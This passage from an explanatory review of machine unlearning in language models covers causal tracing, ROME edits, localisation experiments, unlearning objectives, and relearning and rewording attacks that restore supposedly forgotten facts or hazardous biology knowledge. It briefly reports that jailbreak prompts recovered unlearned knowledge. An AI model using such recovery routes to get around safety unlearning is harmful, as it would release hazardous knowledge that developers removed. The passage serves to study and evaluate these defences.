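Measuring the curvature exactly would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated it from about 20 million tokens of text. The estimate combines how heavily the incoming activations use each direction with how strongly the model's errors depend on each direction of the output. The first measure gives the same kind of information as the covariance C in the least-damage formula. In three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers kept the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature in two of the feed-forward matrices and deleted the rest.

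They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to delete.

| Percentage correct or recited exactly | Original model | Flat directions deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
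| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| School maths problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The quotations are a fairer test than the passages because the researchers used none of them to set up either method. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text like its own examples, while deleting flat directions also removed most of the recitation it did not target.

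Deleting flat directions had little effect on reasoning from information in the prompt but harmed knowledge of facts and, even more, arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The results do not show whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorised many of its sums or because precise calculation needs directions that other tasks rarely use.

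Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. Random damage to Bullinaria's networks also removed the least practised items first. Switching off rarely used directions removes whatever depends on them, so the method can't pick out one passage or fact to forget.

An image-recognition model gave a cleaner result. The researchers had trained it with random wrong labels on a tenth of its pictures, so it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After they deleted flat directions in two layers, the model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these pictures, down from 82%, and the correct label for 67%, up from 11%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67% to 72%. The memorised labels were probably unusually easy to remove without collateral damage because a random label has little in common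 with anything else the model has learned.

Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring memorised text back, and they do not claim to have erased it. Their results therefore meet the output standard but probably not the trace standard.

### Looking for a double dissociation

The full results from Merullo and colleagues contain a double dissociation that they do not discuss. One set of reasoning tests had 27 tasks, including multi-step arithmetic and judging whether sentences about sport were plausible.

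| Percentage correct | Original model | Flat directions deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Sentences about sport | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

This result passes Shallice's test, because each edited model does better than the other on one of the tasks. Two of 27 tasks could show opposite losses by chance, but the loss of arithmetic is unlikely to be a fluke, since it also appeared in school maths problems and a harder maths test. The loss on sport is more doubtful, because BalancedSubnet sometimes made the model repeat a single word even after ordinary prompts. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from broken output rather than lost knowledge.

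Even if both losses are real, this is a double dissociation between broad functions, and it does not require a module for either.

The evidence is weaker for subject areas. Deleting flat directions lowered scores on the harder maths test from 23.4% to 15.8% and left computer science at about 26%. This is a single dissociation, so maths may just be easier to disrupt. BalancedSubnet did more harm to history than to maths, but the two edited models differed by only 4 percentage points on history, which could be chance.

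The results from Cui and colleagues' Mistral model are consistent with separate removal of individual languages, especially English and Chinese. But they measured how well the model predicted brain activity, not how well it used each language. A direct test would compare how the English and Chinese lesions affect reading and writing in both languages.

None of these experiments tested single facts. Deleting a fixed share of the weights, or every rarely used direction, is too crude to separate one fact from another.

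## Does finding where a fact is stored show how to remove it?

Many researchers who want to change or remove a single fact start with localisation, which means finding the components or weights that store or carry it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of a language model, then rewrote individual facts by changing one matrix in one layer.

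### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the input, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
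3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes more probable, that activation carries information about the answer.

Unlike ablation, tracing can detect a head that has a backup, because it tests whether restoring the head helps to bring the answer back.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation to its original value, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, brought back an average of 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

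They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recall what the model has learned about a subject when it reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting the fact in one layer

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory that pairs keys with values. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

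1. It finds the key by running the model on fifty short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations that enter the matrix at the last token.
2. It finds the new value by searching for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It uses the least-damage formula to make the key return the new value.

The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every case, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, such as other places in Seattle, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary training of a single layer reduced this figure to 40%. ROME worked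 best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, as the tracing results had suggested.

ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" doesn't change the answer to "What is Seattle's iconic landmark?", which needs a second edit. Each edit changes what the model retrieves when given a particular name, which is narrower than changing the fact.

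### A poor guide to where to edit

The results of tracing and editing matched on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they also matched for individual facts. They traced 652 facts already stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME normally edits this model at layer 6, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

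They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easiest to change at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. But at layer 6, facts with stronger effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

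Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, and the choice of layer then explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

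One of those goals was erasure, which meant making the true answer as improbable as possible without installing a new one. Tracing was almost no help in choosing a layer even here, where the location of a fact ought to matter most.

A simplified example shows how editing one layer can change an answer that comes from another. Suppose that layer 16 adds 6 to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer affects the answer. Tracing correctly identifies layer 16. But an engineer can get the model to answer "Paris" by making layer 6 add 10 to the score for "Paris". To erase the fact instead, the engineer can make layer 6 subtract 6 from the score for "Seattle".

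Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a change in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows which activations carry the information, but the best place to change the answer can be elsewhere.

In the example, though, layer 16 still adds 6 to the score for "Seattle" after either edit. Reversing the change to layer 6 would bring the old answer back. Hase and colleagues scored only the models' answers, so their results apply to the output standard and don't show whether location matters for removing the trace.

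### The right weights against random ones

Tracing might also have failed because it found the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where a model would store the knowledge. They worked with value vectors. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has a value vector, a fixed list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

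They first tested three existing localisation methods on questions about invented authors. Each method ranked a model's value vectors by relevance to the forget set, and the researchers then unlearned that set by changing only the top 10%. For comparison, they changed a random 10%. They scored the balance between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, with higher scores being better. The random choice beat all three methods in both models. In OLMo 2 it scored 0.582, against 0.542 for the best method. In Llama 3.1 the difference was tiny, 0.529 against 0.525.

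The controlled experiment had three steps.

1. Lee and colleagues trained a model on the retain set only.
2. They chose 10% of its value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors. Everything it learned from the forget set was therefore due to changes in a known place.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set by changing either the chosen vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

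The experiment tested four unlearning methods on two models and compared the results on two measures. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant advantage for the correct vectors, and every p-value was above 0.3. With only five repetitions of each, the tests could have missed a modest difference, but the average scores for the balance between forgetting and retention never differed by more than 0.007.

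The researchers also tried a more direct way of unlearning, in which they trained the model to reproduce the feed-forward outputs it had produced at each layer after step 1. Changing the random vectors achieved this about as well as changing the correct ones. They concluded that successful unlearning does not depend on changing one fixed set of weights.

These tests did not use one advantage of knowing the correct location. Restoring the chosen vectors to their values after step 1 gives exactly the model that never saw the forget set, which meets the retraining standard. Changing only the random vectors cannot produce that model. But an engineer who has not kept the old values has to search for new ones by further training, because they cannot be worked out from the location alone.

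Lee and colleagues also note that their result may not hold for normally trained models, in which any example can change any weight.

### Where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but found that another kind of localisation helped. They relied on earlier research that divides the recall of a fact into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, some feed-forward layers look up facts about the athlete, such as the sport, and add them to the residual stream. If the prompt asks for the sport, later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

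An edit to the extraction stage might stop the model from completing "plays the sport of" correctly. But the sport would still be in the residual stream, where the model could use it to answer a differently worded question. Guo and colleagues expected methods that measure only effects on the output to favour the extraction stage, and found that edits guided by these methods changed a larger share of that stage than of the lookup stage.

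To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations after every layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact's answers do not fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they instead looked for the feed-forward layers that had the largest effect on the answer through the extraction components.

They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the components selected by each localisation method. They let the same number of weights change whether the components were selected by lookup, by tracing or at random.

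Edits to the lookup layers held up better in three tests.

1. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave the new sport more often than after any other localised edit, by a margin of over 40%.
2. The researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information returned after lookup edits, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.
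3. Probes found less of the original answer in the activations. After edits guided by tracing, probes in some early layers still identified the original sport almost every time.

The probe results partly follow from the location of the edits, since changing a late layer cannot affect the activations in earlier ones. The relearning test is better evidence because the edited model could have recovered the facts through any mechanism.

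The advantage did not appear in every test. For example, most methods did about equally well when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf. The relearning test was also informative for only one set of edits, because the CounterFact facts did not return after any edit, and retraining on half the basketball players would naturally lead a model to answer "basketball" for the rest.

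These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. The correct and random vectors in Lee's experiment both came from throughout the model, so each set should have included similar shares of the lookup and extraction stages. The experiment therefore could not have shown a difference between the stages, and it measured the model's outputs, not relearning. The stage of recall you disrupt may matter much more than which individual vectors you change.

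### Vectors for whole concepts

Other researchers have looked for places where ordinary training has concentrated knowledge of one concept. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out which words each value vector makes more probable. A vector that makes "Harry", "wand", "magic" and the beginnings of "Hogwarts" and "Hermione" more probable is a good candidate for storing knowledge about Harry Potter.

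The researchers examined two 7-billion-weight models, Llama 2 and OLMo, each of which has 352,256 such vectors. They used GPT-4 to pick out vectors with a clear theme and checked the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to one vector at a time, and kept the vector only if the model's answers about its concept changed substantially while answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 "concept vectors".

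Standard unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. In Llama 2, after gradient difference, a common method that reverses training on the forget set, the direction of the concept vectors had a similarity of 0.999 to the original, where 1 means identical. The model's answers changed much more. On a scale where 1 means the same wording as before, its answers scored 0.37 on the target concept and 0.45 on unrelated concepts, so much of the change was not specific to the target.

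When Hong and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, the surviving concept vectors became more active and the model again produced knowledge it had supposedly unlearned. Directly damaging these vectors removed the knowledge and made jailbreaks less effective.

The researchers chose these vectors because damaging them had selective effects, so those effects are unsurprising. The jailbreak results are more informative because they weren't used to choose the vectors. But finding 285 such vectors among about 700,000 does not show that most concepts have one, even if the search missed many. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept vector may hold only part of the knowledge about its concept, along with some knowledge about others. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues try to separate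 this mixed knowledge by splitting the vectors into features and editing only those related to the target.

Knowledge can also be stored outside the feed-forward layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, examined token embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. They looked for features shared by tokens related to the same concept, such as "Harry" and "wand", and subtracted those features from the tokens' embeddings. They tested this on 18 concepts with four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

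In Llama 3.1, editing only the embeddings reduced accuracy on the target concept to 46%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with an average embedding left accuracy at 70%, and adding noise left it at 77%. So finding the right tokens was not enough, and removing the right directions from their embeddings made a large difference.

Editing the embeddings also made the knowledge harder to restore. After editing both the embeddings and the feed-forward layers, Suslik and colleagues trained the model briefly on paragraphs about the concept. The model's accuracy rose only to 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods that left the embeddings unchanged. This suggests that some facts survive unlearning because they are stored in more than one place.

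### Planting facts in known weights

A localisation method is difficult to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Comparing it with a second method would show only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to store invented personal data in preselected weights.

1. They took 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups.
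2. They assigned each group a mask, a random 5% of the weights eligible for storage. No two masks overlapped. The embeddings, the last two layers and a few other weights were not eligible.
3. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of the profiles and ordinary text. Text about a profile could change only the weights in its group's mask, while ordinary text could change any weight.
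4. They used three of the groups for the forget set and three for the retain set, including only details that the models had memorised.

The models kept roughly their original scores on general tests. Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the profiles reliably.

Boglioni and colleagues then measured how precisely unlearning methods target the weights in the forget set's masks. If you pick one weight at random from inside these masks and one from outside, the precision score is the probability that comparing the method's changes to the two weights identifies the one inside. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers compared the changes in several ways, including by size and by whether they reversed the original learning, and gave each method its best score.

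They tested three existing methods: AlphaEdit, the null-space editor; MemFlex, which uses training signals to select which modules to change; and SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten without localising them. They compared these with an informed method, which was given the masks and applied gradient difference only to the weights inside them. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

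| Method | Tokens correct, forget set | Tokens correct, retain set | Change in general knowledge score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63% | 59% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 37% | 98% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 18% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Informed method | 2% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses, although its changes fell almost at random with respect to the masks. The informed method's high precision was expected, since the researchers had given it the locations, but it also caused more forgetting and did slightly less damage. The difference in damage was much larger in the 7-billion-weight model, where SimNPO lowered the general knowledge score by 28.8 points and the informed method by 1.5.

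The retain set was easier to protect than it might be in practice. Its questions were always about a different kind of detail from those in the forget set, such as a licence number instead of an email address, because some methods could not distinguish between people when both sets covered the same kind.

To see whether the data would return, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models briefly on other people's details. They then prompted the models 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details exposed at least once. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the informed method. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did. Precision therefore does not seem necessary for resistance, at least to this fairly simple attack.

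It is also unclear how much of the informed method's success came from changing the correct weights. The method used a different training objective from SimNPO and could change only 15% of the eligible weights. A fairer comparison would apply the same objective to a random 15% of those weights, but Boglioni and colleagues report no such test. When Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison, changing the correct weights gave no clear advantage in balancing forgetting against retention. Nobody has yet made this comparison using an attack like the one in LACUNA.

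The task also differed from finding a naturally learned fact because the masks were scattered at random. Every eligible layer contained about the same proportion of the target weights, so a method that chooses whole layers or modules could not score above chance by choosing better ones. AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is therefore little evidence about whether it edits the right layers for ordinary facts. Boglioni and colleagues checked the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the components each method had edited, and it was no better there.

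Above all, the researchers imposed the separation during training. Their results suggest how knowing where knowledge is stored could help an engineer when it is confined to particular weights, but ordinary training doesn't confine it this way. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better by confining it to chosen weights from the start.

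## What is left after a language model has been trained to forget?

Most unlearning methods continue training the model with a new objective, without first finding where the knowledge is stored. The objective is a formula that scores the model's behaviour on the forget set and the retain set, and training changes whichever weights improve the score. What is left afterwards depends largely on what the objective rewards.

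### What the objectives reward

Ordinary training raises log p, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. Gradient ascent lowers log p on the forget set. With a retain term, training minimises the average of log p on the forget set plus λ times a retain loss, where λ sets the balance between the two. Ren and colleagues describe two common retain losses. One is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, and the other measures how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's.

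Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log p has no minimum. Cutting the probability of "heron" from 10% to 1% improves the score by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, until its other abilities collapse.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method, NPO, to prevent this collapse. NPO adapts a form of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only the rejected ones. If p is the answer's current probability and r is p divided by the answer's probability in the original model, the NPO loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant. When β is 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to log p is 2r/(1 + r). It equals 1 at the start, 0.18 when p has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and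 0.02 when p has fallen to a hundredth. Under gradient ascent it stays at 1. The NPO loss also has a lower bound, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits with making unlearning more stable. SimNPO, a simpler variant, drops the comparison with the original model and averages log p over the answer's tokens.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random directions, while a retain term keeps those on harmless text close to what they were (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

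None of these objectives measures what the weights still store. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO score only the model's outputs, so two models with the same outputs on both sets get the same score, even if one no longer stores knowledge of the heron and the other still stores it behind a gate. RMU's objective uses the model's internal activations, but only on particular texts, and a gate could scramble those too. For this reason, Ren and colleagues class RMU as a suppression method, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended for removal.

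The objectives aren't designed to match the retrained twin either. If the twin would give "heron" a probability of 1%, unlearning should stop at 1%. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability below that, and where NPO slows down depends on the probability the original model gave "heron".

According to *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), an objective for erasure would have to reward final weights that do not depend on the erased fact. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had said so, a model that had unlearned the date should end up with the same weights, apart from the usual randomness of training. Scoring a model on this directly would require training other models on altered facts, so developers use objectives that are easier to compute.

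### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, along with a method that subtracts a calculated change from the weights. The tests covered three language models and three kinds of material: recent news, the Harry Potter books, and hazardous biology from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks.

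Researchers deleted one word at a time from each question to see which words the model's answer depended on. After unlearning, models relied on much the same words as before for 70% of the news questions they still answered correctly, and for 35% of those they now got wrong. The models seemed to have stopped responding to the words that used to lead them to the answer.

The researchers then reworded the questions without changing the weights. On average, the models recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about news, 31% of those about the books and 54% of those about hazardous biology. The biology figure is the weakest evidence, because the researchers tried several wordings of each question and a model with no knowledge would sometimes have picked the right option by luck. A model is much less likely to guess a detail from a news story.

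With longer training, some of the methods damaged the models, which began to give irrelevant or meaningless answers and, in the worst cases, ignored the question entirely. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the methods penalising all the words in the forget set. A text about a murder also contains common words such as "when", "did" and "get", which the model needs for other topics.

As training continued, NPO with one kind of retain term went from leaving the knowledge highly recoverable to being highly destructive. RMU was less destructive, but longer training did little to make the knowledge harder to recover. No method came close to avoiding both problems. Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma, but the finding covers six combinations of methods and does not show that every method must face it.

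### What changes inside the model

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where unlearning takes effect. They taught two models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to forget two of the authors by preferring answers such as "I don't know". They repeated this with different combinations of English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

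The effect of unlearning depended heavily on the language used. When Qwen had learned the facts in English, unlearning in English lowered its score on English questions from 93 to about 3, while unlearning in Chinese lowered it by only 7 points. But when Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, even though it could hardly answer the questions in English beforehand.

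For most questions, unlearning barely changed the activations in Qwen's early and middle layers. The main differences appeared in the later layers, where the model turns its internal state into words. On Chinese questions, however, another analysis clearly separated the activations before and after unlearning as early as layer 10.

Xiang and colleagues also found that they could undo much of the forgetting without retraining, by shifting the model's activations as it answered. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They adjusted the strength of the shift on the forgotten questions themselves, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider would typically achieve. But they calculated the shift from data about other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts, and the model must still have had them.

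The researchers also found that the unlearned model's activations remained clearly different from those of the base model, which had not been trained on any of the invented authors. This is weaker evidence of a trace, because the unlearned model still retained information about 198 invented authors and had been trained to answer questions about them. Even perfect unlearning would not have turned it back into the base model. A better comparison would be a model trained only on those 198 authors. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses retrained models as its reference, and reports that success at the output does not guarantee that an unlearned model's internal representations match those of a retrained model.

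### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger developed a test that many later researchers have used. They made Llama 3 unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that would be little help in guessing one another, so if accuracy on the remaining fifth returned, the retraining could not have taught the model those answers.

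Researchers tried to remove knowledge with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, then retrained the models. For facts learned in pretraining, the model's long initial training on general text, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This figure is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 75% on four-choice questions, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 66%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have regained 41 of the 50 points above chance, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

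To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They taught the model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, and retraining on the others quickly raised it to 83%. The test cannot prove that knowledge is gone, though, because if the facts were each hidden in a different way, uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

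The results were different when an ordinary model learned the invented birthdays and then unlearned them. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after each of the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. The original model probably scored close to 100% after being taught the birthdays. If so, a recovery below 35% is about what we would expect from a model with no trace of them. By this test, the other two methods, both quite simple, may have removed facts the model had recently learned.

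Retraining can bring knowledge back without using facts from the forget set. *BLUR* (2025) found that even loosely related text partly reversed unlearning, and that text with more overlap reversed more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to sentence structure as well as subject matter. Training a model on sentences structured like those in the forget set, but about other people or things, can restore answers it had forgotten.

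### Why untrained items come back

Researchers saw this kind of recovery in small networks long before language models existed. In *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) trained a network to link written words to sets of features that stood for their meanings. When they damaged the network and retrained it on most of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out. They had paired words and meanings at random, so the network could not have worked out the missing pairs from the others. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) found a similar effect when new learning, rather than damage, had disturbed the old associations. Rehearsing some of the old associations helped restore the rest.

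This happens because different items share weights. Suppose a network has three weights, all equal to 1. Its answer for item A is the sum of the first two, and its answer for item B is the sum of the last two, so both answers are 2.

1. Damage sets the middle weight to 0. Both answers fall to 1.
2. We retrain the network on A alone. Training spreads the correction evenly over the two weights that A uses, which become 1.5 and 0.5.
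3. The answer for A is 2 again. The answer for B is now 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so B has regained half of what it lost.

B's recovery depends on both weights it uses. Retraining on A partly repaired the weight B shares with A, and B's other weight had survived the damage.

Retraining a model on more of the forgotten items also restores more of the others. In a single linear layer, retraining can cancel only the part of the damage that lies in the span of the retrained items' keys. If the damage and the keys have random directions in d dimensions, retraining on n items removes about n/d of the squared error on any other item, as long as n is smaller than d. For example, retraining on 18 items in 30 dimensions removes about 60% of that error.

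Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain the failure of unlearning similarly. Training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the fact itself or by weakening what the model knows about capitals or the word "is". Later training that needs this general knowledge will repair it, making "Paris" more likely again. By comparing the weight changes that each fact called for in a small Llama model, Sondej and Yang estimated that unlearning the fact about Paris would affect "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself.

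They also examined 50 unlearning runs and divided each at the point where the model's error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining on other facts often undid the forgetting that happened after this point, but not before it. Deeb and Roger had accepted a drop of up to 5% in retain-set accuracy, which may be why they recovered so much.

If collateral damage is one reason that knowledge can be recovered after unlearning, a more selective method might both do less damage and make the knowledge harder to recover.

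### Removing only what is specific

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to leave the general representations alone.

1. It runs the model on the forget set and records the activations that enter each feed-forward module it edits, along with the gradients, the training signals that tell the module how to change its output.
2. It finds the directions that are most common in each. These mostly represent general matters such as grammar.
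3. It removes those directions from both and calculates the change to the weights from what is left.

The change to a weight matrix is the gradient multiplied by the activation, so removing a direction from the activations when computing this change leaves the matrix's output for inputs along that direction the same as before. AlphaEdit protects retained keys in a similar way, but CIR protects whatever the texts in the forget set have in common.

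The researchers tested CIR on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions with Llama 3.1, using Deeb and Roger's retraining test. They stopped CIR when the model's error on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the other methods a rise of 3%. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best other method in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the other methods reduced accuracy by almost nothing. In biology, the best of them reduced it by at most about one percentage point, since CIR's own reduction cannot exceed 100 points.

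CIR took less than three seconds of computing per fact on one processor. However, the researchers tested it on only a few hundred facts, and they expect that making a model safe would require removing far more. They also warn that CIR may not work for general tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text, and CIR would leave those in place. Allowing CIR to do more damage brought little extra benefit, which fits their explanation.

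Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, combine localisation with geometry in a method called LOCUS.

1. To find the components that matter, it swaps activations between hazardous questions and harmless questions on the same topic, and measures the effect on the answers.
2. In those components, it finds the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. It then weakens the part of them that doesn't overlap with directions the model needs for other tasks.
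3. It applies further unlearning to about 1% of the weights in these components, after removing the parts of each change that would most affect other tasks.

In Qwen3, LOCUS reduced average accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests, whereas it kept 87.4% when gradient ascent was used to produce a similar amount of forgetting. When only a few components could be changed, choosing them by localisation also worked better than choosing the same number at random, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiment with value vectors.

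Das and Roy also made separate copies of the model forget one subject each.

| Qwen3: percentage correct | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Biology unlearned | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity unlearned | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Chemistry unlearned | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 |

Any two of the edited models form a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test and is much cleaner than any in the brain-damaged patients. But when Das and Roy briefly retrained the models on 100 other biology questions, the models regained most of their lost accuracy.

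| Qwen3: percentage correct in biology | After unlearning | After 25 retraining steps | After 100 retraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 |

After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained 76% of what it had lost, and the gradient ascent model had regained 99%. Das and Roy describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

LOCUS would have looked more successful if judged by probes alone. In the layers it edited, probe accuracy on biology fell from more than 76% to about 31.5%, close to chance. After gradient ascent, accuracy was still 67% or 68%. Either LOCUS left knowledge that these probes could not detect, or the model relearned much of the subject in 100 steps.

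### Comparing with a model that never knew

A model that knows ordinary biology may learn hazardous biology quickly even if it never knew any. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of a trace only if a model that never saw the material learns it more slowly. Deeb and Roger criticised earlier studies of relearning speed for lacking a reliable baseline. Das and Roy compared LOCUS only with other unlearning methods, so their results cannot show how much of the 21-point rise was recovery and how much was new learning.

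Even when an item left out of retraining recovers, we need to compare the result with a network that never learned the item. In the three-weight example, a twin that learned only A has weights of 1, 1 and 0. If we damage and retrain it in the same way, its answer for B rises from 0 to 0.5. The network that had learned B improves by the same amount, so the trace of B shows only in the final answers, which are 1.5 for that network and 0.5 for the twin.

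Studies of image classifiers show that recovery after an attack can be misleading evidence that a network kept what it was meant to forget. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes classifiers retrained from scratch without one class of picture, which therefore had no memory of it to recover. They scored 0% on that class at first, but after one relearning attack their reported scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, ranged from 19.6% to 89.4%. Classifiers that had seen the class and unlearned it with a method called SCRUB scored lower after the same attack, from 1.4% to 65.3%.

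*UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators and got opposite results on two sets of pictures. After brief further training on handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the forgotten digit less often than the retrained model did. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced the forgotten kind of face more often, which is evidence that a trace remained. The digit result doesn't prove clean removal either, because a model that relearns something less readily than the retrained model also fails the retraining standard.

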